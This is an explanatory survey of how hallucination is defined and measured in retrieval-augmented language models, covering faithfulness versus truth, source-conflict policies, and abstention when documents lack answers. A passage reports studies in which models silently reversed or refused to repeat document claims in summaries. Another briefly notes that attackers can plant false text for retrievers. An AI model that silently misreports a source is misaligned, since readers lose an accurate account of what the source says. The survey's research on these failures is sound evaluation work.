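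A supported claim can still be a wrong answer, for instance if the model picked the wrong name from the right passage. For long answers, $u_{\text{sup}}$ therefore starts from the probability that the model gave to the claim's tokens with the passages in its input. For an unsupported claim, FRANQ assumes that the model drew on memory. It removes the passages, runs the same tokens through the model again, and multiplies their probabilities:

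$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t \in S(c)} p(y_t \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

In this formula **x** is the question, and *S*(*c*) is the set of positions in the answer where the claim's tokens stand. The product is not yet a probability of being true. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, however true the claim is. The main version of FRANQ corrects this with a few hundred labelled claims. It fits a curve that turns raw scores into the share of claims that were true at that score, with one curve for supported claims and another for unsupported ones. (For short answers, the researchers replace both measures with others that sample several answers and check how much they differ.)

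Suppose AlignScore gives the chatbot's claim about EU law a 0.1 probability of being supported. Suppose also that the corrected estimates of its truth are 0.6 if it is supported and 0.9 if it is not, because the model saw the 14-day rule many times in training. Then

$$\text{FRANQ}(c) = 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.87$$

If the free-postage claim has the same values except for a memory-based estimate of 0.2, it gets 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. AlignScore alone would give both claims the same score, 0.1.

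The experiments confirm that a method that detects unsupported claims well can still be poor at detecting false ones. Fadeeva and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked the claims it was meant to find above the rest (the area under the precision-recall curve). AlignScore scored 0.907 at finding Llama 3B's unsupported claims, compared with about 0.63 for a random order. At finding the false claims in the same answers, it scored 0.075, barely above the 0.06 expected by chance.

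FRANQ scored 0.140 on the false claims, which was the best result for that model but still weak, since most of the claims it flagged would be true. Its main version also came first for Falcon 3B, but simpler measures beat it for Llama 8B and Gemma 4B. On short answers, averaged over four sets of questions, it came first for all four models tested. It beat the best method outside the FRANQ family by 0.002 to 0.022, and AlignScore alone by 0.045 to 0.216. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating support as a stand-in for truth, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

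### Positions in between

It is possible to forgive true additions without forgiving contradictions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formalizes this rule for an answer *a* and a reference text *R*:

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a, R) = 1 \iff \exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \models \neg c \;\lor\; \left(\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\, \text{true}(c)\right)$$

An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a checkable claim that is false. If the help page is the reference, the claim about EU law passes and the claim about free postage fails. "Water is odorless" also fails, even though it is true, because the passage contradicts it.

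#### Separate names for separate cells

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) calls an unsupported claim a "hallucination" only if it is incorrect, and "self-knowledge" if it is correct. A claim that is supported but incorrect counts as "noise sensitivity", because the model has picked up something wrong or irrelevant from the passages. Despite its name, a "self-knowledge" score does not establish that the claims came from the model's memory.

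They tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. Their published rates fill in the whole grid, here for GPT-4 with a keyword retriever and with a dense one:

| Claims in the answers | Keyword retriever | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and correct | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| Supported but incorrect ("noise sensitivity") | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| Unsupported but correct ("self-knowledge") | 3.4% | 1.4% |
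| Unsupported and incorrect ("hallucination") | 8.7% | 5.7% |

With the better retriever, the share of supported claims rose by five percentage points, but the share of correct claims rose by only one. Some of the claims that gained support were still incorrect. A later system, *RAGentA* (2025), also improved faithfulness more than correctness. It scored 0.70 for faithfulness on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.64 for a standard system that started from the same retrieved documents. Their correctness scores were nearly the same, at 0.835 and 0.826 on a scale from −1 to 2.

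Many of GPT-4's "incorrect" claims are probably true but irrelevant, so the results don't show that almost a third of its claims faithfully repeated false documents. Ru and colleagues call a claim correct only if it follows from a reference answer, so a true detail that the reference answer leaves out counts as incorrect. For six of the ten fields, GPT-4 had written the long reference answers by expanding short ones.

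LatticeFlow AI's commercial *RAG Hallucination* test also uses the narrow definition of hallucination. A correct answer written entirely from memory therefore gets a perfect score, though it would get the worst possible score for faithfulness.

#### Grades of hallucination

Bao and colleagues instead kept the strict definition and asked how much each hallucination matters. Their annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, could mark a span as *unwanted*, *benign* or *questionable*. A benign span is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome. People may disagree about whether a questionable span is a hallucination.

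Models rank differently depending on which labels are counted as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries and ranked fourth of ten models. When questionable and benign hallucinations were also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. GPT-4o's rate rose less, from 39% to 66%. These models date from 2024. The rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

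The grades are informative but hard to apply consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators reached 0.75 when separating consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. Agreement fell to 0.58 when benign cases were grouped with the consistent ones and questionable cases formed a third group. Even the water example is hard to grade. The passage contradicts the statement, which suggests an unwanted hallucination, but world knowledge supports the statement, which suggests a benign one. Whether the correction is welcome depends on whether the reader wants to learn about water or needs an accurate report of a strange document.

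#### Correct answers with bad citations

Lawyers need both a correct answer and an authority they can cite for it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, therefore scored legal research tools separately on *correctness* and *groundedness*. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, put them to three commercial tools in spring 2024, and graded the answers by hand.

Suppose a tool correctly answers that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They count a correct but ungrounded answer only as incomplete, because it makes no false statement about the law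 or a source.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but comparing the tools is still useful. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only about 20% of its answers were both correct and grounded, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. The "incomplete" category includes both refusals and correct answers without citations, although a lawyer could do much more with a correct answer than with a refusal.

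### Faithful to a wrong or outdated document

When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. It cited a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which is real, describes that standard accurately, and still stands. But the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the standard no longer applied.

Magesh and colleagues class this as a hallucination because the answer is incorrect. They call a correct answer grounded when it rests on the law that actually governs the question. They note that computer scientists instead call an answer grounded when it agrees with the documents provided, even if those documents are wrong. The answer here could be grounded in that sense.

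A document can also mislead a model that receives only part of it. Lexis+ AI reported that sleeping on state-owned land was a crime in Missouri, and cited a case in which the state's Supreme Court struck down that law. The description of the law came from the court's account of the facts and its analysis. If the retriever returned only a passage like that, the answer was faithful to the retrieved context even though the full opinion contradicted it.

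No faithfulness score can detect such errors, because the score depends only on the answer and the retrieved context. Suppose one customer asked the shop's chatbot about the box the day before the shop dropped the rule, and another asked the day after. The help page and the answer were the same on both days, so any checker that compares the two texts must give the same score, although the answer was true on the first day and false on the second. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own checker, which can miss errors that incorrect passages consistently support.

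FRANQ can fail here too. If the box claim has a 0.95 probability of being supported, and its estimated chance of being true is 0.9 if supported and 0.3 if not, its score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. The outdated rule therefore scores as high as the true claim about EU law did.

Fadeeva and colleagues studied this problem by having GPT-4o rewrite half the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a different date or place. They measured how well each method picked out wrong answers for removal, on a scale where 0 is no better than removing answers at random and 1 is perfect. AlignScore alone scored −0.03. For this test, they changed FRANQ to also check supported claims against the model's memory, and it scored 0.48. The memory check alone scored 0.41.

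Memory can therefore reveal some errors in documents. But these passages came from Wikipedia, and the models' training data probably included many of the original facts. A model has no memory of a small web shop's box rule, and if the law changed recently, its memory may be as outdated as the document. Whether to trust memory or the document when they disagree is a separate question.

The other approach is to check the documents themselves. *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of evaluation tools, includes such a check for regulated fields such as banking. It keeps dated versions of the document collection and tests whether the documents behind an answer were current when someone relied on it. The result can also be "unknown", which is useful when the records are incomplete. This would work for the web shop only if somebody had recorded the end of the box rule. Nobody removed the old page, so the shop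 may not have recorded the change either.

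## Which source counts when documents and memory disagree

A chatbot that repeats an outdated box rule from the shop's help page is faithful to the page but wrong about the shop's current rule. Whether this counts as a hallucination depends on the *conflict policy*, the rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. Researchers often don't state their policy. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) makes the conflict policy part of the definition.

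### A definition that includes the policy

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because the answer contradicts the passage, while one who works on answering questions without documents might not, because the answer is true. Liu and colleagues argue that both researchers apply the same definition but fill in its parts differently.

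The *reference world* *W* is whatever settles the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the position on a chessboard. The *view* *V*(*W*, *x*) is the portion of that world that the model gets for the input *x*. The conflict policy *P* settles disagreements between sources. A *truth function* then gives each claim *c* one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

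An answer *y* with the set of claims *C*(*y*) hallucinates if at least one of them comes out false:

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

The answer "Holmes has no real address" is false, and so a hallucination, if the passage about Holmes is the reference world, but it is true if real-world facts override the passage.

In their example of retrieval-augmented generation, the user asserts that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. The reference world is the whole document collection plus general world knowledge, and retrieved documents override both the model's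 memory and the question. Both claims about Freedstadt are false by this standard, so the answer contains a hallucination.

The population claim counts as unknown because the reference world contains no population figure for the fictional country. This label is debatable, because a country that doesn't exist has no real inhabitants, just as it has no real capital. The only difference is that the document mentions the capital.

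The chatbot's five claims about the laptop get different values depending on the reference world and the policy. In this table, "outside facts" include the EU directive and the shop's current practice:

| Claim | Help page alone | Page and outside facts, documents override | Page and outside facts, best available evidence wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 21 days to return it | True | True | True |
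| You have 30 days to return it | False | False | False |
| EU law gives online buyers at least 14 days | Unknown | True | True |
| Return postage is free | Unknown | False | False |
| You need the original box | True | True | False |

Changing the policy affects only the box claim, because the page and the outside facts disagree only on that point. Widening the reference world affects two claims. Even under the "best evidence" policy, an evaluator who had only the old page would mark the box claim true.

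If the help page alone is the reference world, only the 30-day claim is a hallucination. Source-based definitions would also count the claims about EU law and postage, but Liu and colleagues want evaluators to mark such claims as unknown. The choice of definition makes a big difference in practice, since most of the hallucinated text in RAGTruth was unverifiable rather than contradicted.

The new definition therefore covers the older ones only with an extra rule. Liu and colleagues come close to such a rule when they describe the source article in their news summary example as complete and authoritative. If "complete" means that anything missing from the article is false, every unsupported claim becomes a hallucination again. But applied to the help page, the same rule would make the 14-day claim "false" even though it is true in the world, which is an odd result for a truth function. Counting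 unknown claims separately seems cleaner.

### Objections and limits

Some researchers think that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, and that a model would not hallucinate if it abstained whenever it was unsure. Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining helps, but they give an example where it isn't enough. If a web agent's internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button, the agent can avoid a false statement by admitting that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still can't finish the task.

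Liu and colleagues argue that better retrieval alone would not solve the problem, because it changes only the view, the information available to the model. A model can still misread a correct document, and retrieval does little for a question such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. They also defend a common definition against the objection that fields with their own metrics and remedies don't need one. They argue that it helps to explain why a remedy works in one field and fails in another, or why a model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about the world.

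They admit that evaluators using their framework still face difficult choices, including how to split an answer into claims and what to do with hedged ones. Questions about the world at large have no complete reference world, so evaluators must measure consistency with a limited, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The choice of policy may also be subjective when sources disagree.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs, excluding cases where a model is unsure but answers confidently because its training rewarded confident answers. But the formula also cannot always distinguish the two, because it uses only the claims in the output, which can be identical in both cases.

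### From ignored documents to obeyed ones

Researchers study conflicts by planting them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They made many such substitutions and kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then computed a memorization ratio:

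$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers that gave the original name and *p*ₛ the share that gave the substitute.

Their main model, T5, rarely gave the substitute name in more than half of cases after training on Natural Questions. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name. For questions that appeared in the training data, or whose answers did, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

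Training seems to have caused much of this resistance to documents. Models trained with poorly matched passages ignored documents more. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted names to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered news questions, which were not in the training data, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. Clumsy substitutions may also have caused some of the original resistance, since human readers found the intended answer in only 82% of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91% of the originals.

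By 2024, models erred more often by following a wrong document than by ignoring a correct one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with a page containing the answer. They then altered the answer on the page by varying amounts. When only the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus, the most resistant model, did so 31% of the time.

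Models were more likely to reject an error in a document when the error was extreme. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but went back to its wrong answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Models also followed documents less when they had been confident without them. Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple conflict policy. The system answers once with the document and once without it, checks how high the model's confidence in each answer ranks among answers of the same kind, and keeps the higher-ranked one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The rate at which it wrongly followed a document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (These rates are lower than those above because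 Wu and colleagues calculated them over a broader set of cases.)

### Current models

In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, two recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, followed a short false document almost every time. A further test on 100 questions varied only the instruction. When the prompt required an answer based only on the document, all five models tested adopted its false statement practically every time. When the prompt instead told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 6% of cases, Claude in 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%. Two open models followed it more often, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 71%.

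For the commercial models, following the document is largely a default that developers can reverse. It also doesn't always override a correct answer from memory. Of the 450 questions from which the 100 were drawn, Claude correctly answered only 52% without a document and GPT-5.5 62%, because many of the facts were obscure.

Instructions work less well against longer, more convincing passages. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first asked a model the same question in several ways to find the answer it gave from memory. They then gave it a passage that supported that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model answered that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

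When prompted to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction, and only 33.7% with a plausible one. When it was prompted to use only the passage, an absurd contradiction lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. The model therefore sometimes relied on the document when it should have used memory, and vice versa.

GPT-5.5 could have done much better because it is a newer model, because it was warned about errors, or because the documents were one sentence long. The questions also differed. Sun and colleagues chose questions with more than one acceptable answer, so their "correct" answer from memory was the one the model had preferred.

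Open models vary more. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports that a passage with a false fact changed the answers of models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families in 42% to 54% of nearly 5,900 cases. In most of the remaining cases, the models ignored the passage.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *MisleadQA* that a document can mislead a model without containing any false statement. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions, such as the minimum wage in a given US state on a given date. Some passages gave a wrong figure for the date in question, while others gave the same figure correctly but for a different date, place or entity. Among questions that the models answered correctly without a document, the false passage moved them to the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases and the true but inapplicable one in 29.3%.

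Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and to choose "Insufficient information" if none applied, roughly halved the errors from inapplicable passages. But this was mainly because the models abstained far more often, and they also became less accurate when the correct passage was present. The models had to choose an option letter without reasoning first, so stronger models that check dates step by step may well do better.

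#### Documents that models won't repeat

A model can misreport a document that conflicts with its memory, even when its only task is to summarize that document. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair had the same form but different central claims, one that models would accept and one that they would reject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 99% of the acceptable claims and 66.7% of the others. A summary that added a separate disclaimer still counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged.

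Readers can see when a model refuses to repeat a document's claim, but if it silently reverses the claim, they have no hint that the source contains the opposite. On safety-related documents, which included health misinformation and social stereotypes, Claude refused in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed it in 46.9%. Tulu had reversed only 6.2% of these claims before its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a common way to make models more helpful and less harmful. Many people would be glad that a model does not pass on health misinformation, but a silent reversal would misinform a researcher who needs to know what a misleading leaflet claims.

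These experiments are less informative about how often current models ignore *correct* documents, because most of the planted documents are false and a model that ignores them is usually right. In older work, Augenstein reports that documents change models' answers least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is worrying because documents matter most for changing facts, where memory is most likely to be out of date.

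### Strict use, mixed use and no documents

A developer can also let the model combine both sources. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts. The strict prompt allowed only the retrieved passages and required the reply "NO_ANSWER" if they didn't clearly support an answer. The mixed prompt allowed both passages and general knowledge. The third gave no documents. The researchers split 3,000 questions about Wikipedia articles (from the HotpotQA dataset) and 1,500 medical questions into smaller questions called facets. Each model answered the facets one by one and then combined its answers.

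The scores below measure how many words the final answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Questions | Model | Strict | Mixed | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |
| Medical, complex | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
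| | Llama 3 8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |

On these harder questions, every model did worse with the strict prompt than with no documents, and did best or tied for best with the mixed prompt. But the scoring puts the strict prompt at a disadvantage, because "NO_ANSWER" scores zero even when the passages don't contain the answer and the model has followed the prompt. The scoring also penalizes long answers; on one question, "Billy Vessels" scored 1.00, while a full sentence with the same name scored 0.16. About 30% of the questions got worse answers with the mixed prompt than with the strict one, which the averages don't show. The models are small or old by now, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

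Elchafei and colleagues also conclude that models often override good evidence. They label a facet "overridden" if the retriever found relevant passages and the model failed with the strict prompt but succeeded with the mixed prompt or without documents. They gave this label to 42.3% of facets in HotpotQA and 28.4% in the medical set. The retriever found nothing relevant for only 5.8% and 7.0% of facets, respectively.

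Their own example shows why this label proves less than its name suggests. One facet asked whether Billy Vessels, an American football player, had won the Heisman Trophy. The strict prompt produced no answer, and the other two produced a correct yes. The passages closely resembled the question but, by their own account, didn't fully support the answer. Memory filled a gap, and the model had little evidence to override. Comparing prompts can't distinguish filling a gap from overriding evidence, because that would require evidence about what caused the answer inside the model.

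### When documents should prevail

The case for strict document authority is strongest for private records such as this shop's return terms, because what a model learned about returns in training probably comes from other shops. The case is also strong for records that change after training. Strict authority also makes a system easier to audit, because when every answer follows the documents, the shop can trace a wrong answer to a page and correct the page.

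Sometimes the user is asking about the document itself. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of a program that extracts information from clinical notes. It should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge.

Developers can train a model to follow this policy. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, used passages with substituted names and gave each finished answer a reward:

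$$r = \begin{cases} +\alpha_0 & \text{if it contains only the substituted name} \\ -\alpha_0 & \text{if it contains the original name} \\ -\alpha_1 & \text{if it contains neither} \end{cases}$$

The α values set the size of the reward and the penalties. Further terms discourage the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour or repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it answers from the documents and ignores its memory. But the rewarded answer is usually false, because the original name was correct. The training therefore teaches a model to repeat a mistaken record as readily as an updated one.

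The main reason to let a model question a document is that the document may be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that Google's AI summaries once recommended putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found erroneous or satirical pages. An attacker can also plant false text where a retriever will find it. Longpre and colleagues suggested that models that tend to keep to their memorized answers might have some accidental protection against such attacks. When they replaced a number or date in a document with a name or place, on questions like those in the training data, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time.

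This protection fails for the shop's box rule because a model has no memory of it. A competent attacker would also choose a plausible falsehood, the kind models accept most readily.

A sensible policy can rank sources differently for different claims. Suppose the shop's help page gave a return period of 7 days. The page would be the right source for the shop's stated terms, but the EU directive gives the buyer 14 days, and a policy that always ranked the page first would mark "You have only 7 days" as true. The chatbot could instead report that the shop's stated terms allow 7 days and add that EU law appears to give the buyer longer. The claim about EU law would come from memory and might be wrong, so adding the directive to the document collection would be better still.

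### When two documents disagree

A rule that documents override memory doesn't help when the documents disagree with each other, such as when one help page gives 21 days and another gives 30. The model's choice can then depend on the arbitrary order of the documents. When Wang and colleagues supplied a correct passage together with the false one, the models chose the false answer in 38.1% of cases if the false passage came first and 3.9% if the correct passage came first.

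The share of passages supporting an answer also affects whether the model gives it. In an experiment in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), researchers replaced the answer in a growing share of the retrieved passages. With a quarter of the passages altered, the model gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10%. With three quarters altered, the rates were 22% and 49%. Following the majority is reasonable if the passages are independent, but extra copies of an old help page add no evidence beyond the first.

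A model can also report the disagreement. FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark, includes 1,500 cases in which documents contradict each other, and a model passes only if it points this out. *Thomson* (2026) relates this to legal practice, where a system has to detect contradictions in retrieved material and should not arbitrarily pick a side.

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) tries to measure how much the passages disagree before the model answers. A small model reads each passage and divides a total weight of 1 between the possible answers and "don't know". Suppose it gives 0.8 to "21 days" and 0.2 to "don't know" for one help page, and 0.7 to "30 days" and 0.3 to "don't know" for another. The conflict between the pages is the product of the weights on the incompatible answers, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

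An older rule for combining evidence discards the conflict and rescales what remains, which would leave 0.14 for "don't know". Hossain and colleagues instead add the whole conflict to "don't know" at the most cautious setting of their method, which brings it to 0.62. The system uses this number to choose whether to answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain. The researchers estimate that on ambiguous questions it hallucinated in 34.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method that checks retrieval quality. The "don't know" value still can't be used to tell which of the two help pages is current.

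## Answering when the documents do not contain the answer

A conflict policy determines which source to follow when sources disagree, but often the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. Suppose a customer asks the web shop's chatbot whether the shop delivers to Malta, and the retriever finds only the page about returns. The chatbot can decline to answer, or it can answer from memory or by guessing.

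When a customer asks where a shop delivers, a system may fail to answer correctly for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. The collection may lack the answer because the shop never wrote it down. The retriever may have missed the shop's delivery page, which is a retrieval failure. Or the model may have received the page but ignored or misread it, which is a generation failure. The model can't distinguish the first two cases because its input is the same in both.

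If the shop does deliver to Malta and the chatbot answers no, every definition counts this as a hallucination in all three cases, at least if the shop's pages are right. The definitions differ only over a correct yes:

| Situation | Judged by the retrieved context | Judged by truth | Judged by the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection lacks the answer | Hallucination | No hallucination | Grounding violation |
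| The retriever missed the answer | Hallucination | No hallucination | No violation |
| The model had the answer in its context | No hallucination | No hallucination | No violation |

The term in the last column, *grounding violation*, comes from *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026). It means an answer that the document collection does not support, whether or not the answer is true. Read literally, this definition does not count a lucky guess in the second case as a violation, because the collection supports the answer even though the model never saw the relevant page.

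Declining to answer is not a hallucination under any of these definitions, but the wording can make a refusal false. When the retriever has missed the delivery page, "I couldn't find this" is true but "Our help pages don't cover delivery" is false.

### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give a test for whether the retrieved text contains an answer. For a question *Q* and a context *C*:

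$$\text{sufficient}(Q, C) \iff \exists A' : A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

An answer is plausible if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, even if it is false. The shop's outdated help page is therefore sufficient for the question of whether a laptop needs its original box, though it leads to the wrong answer.

Sufficiency is a stricter standard than relevance. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that the web error is supposedly named after. A passage on the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but insufficient, because it mentions no laboratory. Sufficient context must also rule out other possible answers. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in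 Texas, but the context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Context is also insufficient if it contradicts itself, as when two help pages give different return periods.

Sufficiency concerns only the question and the context, while support concerns a claim, so a system can check sufficiency before writing anything. The yes-or-no label is awkward for questions with several parts. If the customer asks about both the return period and delivery to Malta, the help page is insufficient, but the best reply would still answer the first part and decline the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines these partly covered questions and notes that earlier tests score only one answer per question.

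Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels, while checking whether the known answer appeared in the context matched 81%. The sample is small, and some tests of sufficiency are easier than they look. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) found that counting the words shared by question and passage almost perfectly separated answerable questions from unrelated ones, but did little better than chance when people had written unanswerable questions about the same passage. On six datasets built to limit such shortcuts, their small scorer ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model.

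### What models do when the answer is missing

Joren and colleagues found that models from 2024 declined to answer less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and 66.1% when the documents lacked the information needed to answer. Passages on the right subject seem to have made it more likely to guess.

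In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found the opposite effect. They gave 27 models access to a March 2025 copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft and asked 300 questions about later additions to the game, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. On average, the models said they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time with one search. The other replies included made-up numbers and flat denials that the item existed, and Thakur and colleagues counted neither as abstention.

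The two results are compatible. All of Joren and colleagues' questions had answers that a model might find or remember, so fewer abstentions could mean more correct answers. Thakur and colleagues chose facts that were missing from the wiki copy and, as far as they could check, from the models' training. Retrieved text may also make a missing answer easier to detect. Gemma 4 declined to answer the question about copper armor after noting that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

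Letting the models request up to two more searches reversed some of the improvement. Correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a "Sulfur Cube" after one search, but then searched further and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

Telling a model to decline does not reliably stop it from answering. Chen, Hua and Xiao instructed 12 open models, with at most 32 billion parameters each, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. But results depend heavily on the test. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three open models given a similar instruction reached F1 scores above 0.88 at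 detecting unanswerable questions in one dataset.

### Eighteen questions with no answer in the collection

Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, tested three commercial products in August 2026. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, then found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They kept these 18 questions as "canaries", which a system that answers only from its documents should decline to answer.

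They uploaded the same 1,000 documents to OpenAI's file search (running GPT-5.4), Google's File Search (running Gemini 3 Flash) and CustomGPT.ai (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each product received every question three times, giving 54 canary trials per product. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without knowing which product had written them, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the answers.

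| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary trials answered, of 54 | 12 | 53 | 9 |
| Of these, correct | 6 | 33 | 6 |
| Of these, wrong | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Questions declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |

The three products had nearly the same accuracy on the questions they attempted, but Gemini answered almost every canary question, while the other two declined most of them. Of the 74 canary answers, 45 were correct, so there were 29 hallucinations if only false answers count and 74 if every grounding violation counts. Gemini also had the highest accuracy across all questions, partly because its correct canary answers counted in its favour.

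Do Rosario and colleagues attribute the correct canary answers to memory. They expect the same habit to produce fabrications on private documents, because a model has no memory of their contents. This is plausible, but they tested only public facts.

#### Retrieval failures and generation failures

The collection did contain the answers to the other 982 questions, so any failure arose in retrieval or generation. CustomGPT.ai declined to answer in 289 of these trials, and 258 of those refusals included no citations. Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that its retriever had found nothing in those 258 trials. But a refusal needs few citations, so they could also be missing because the system declined to answer.

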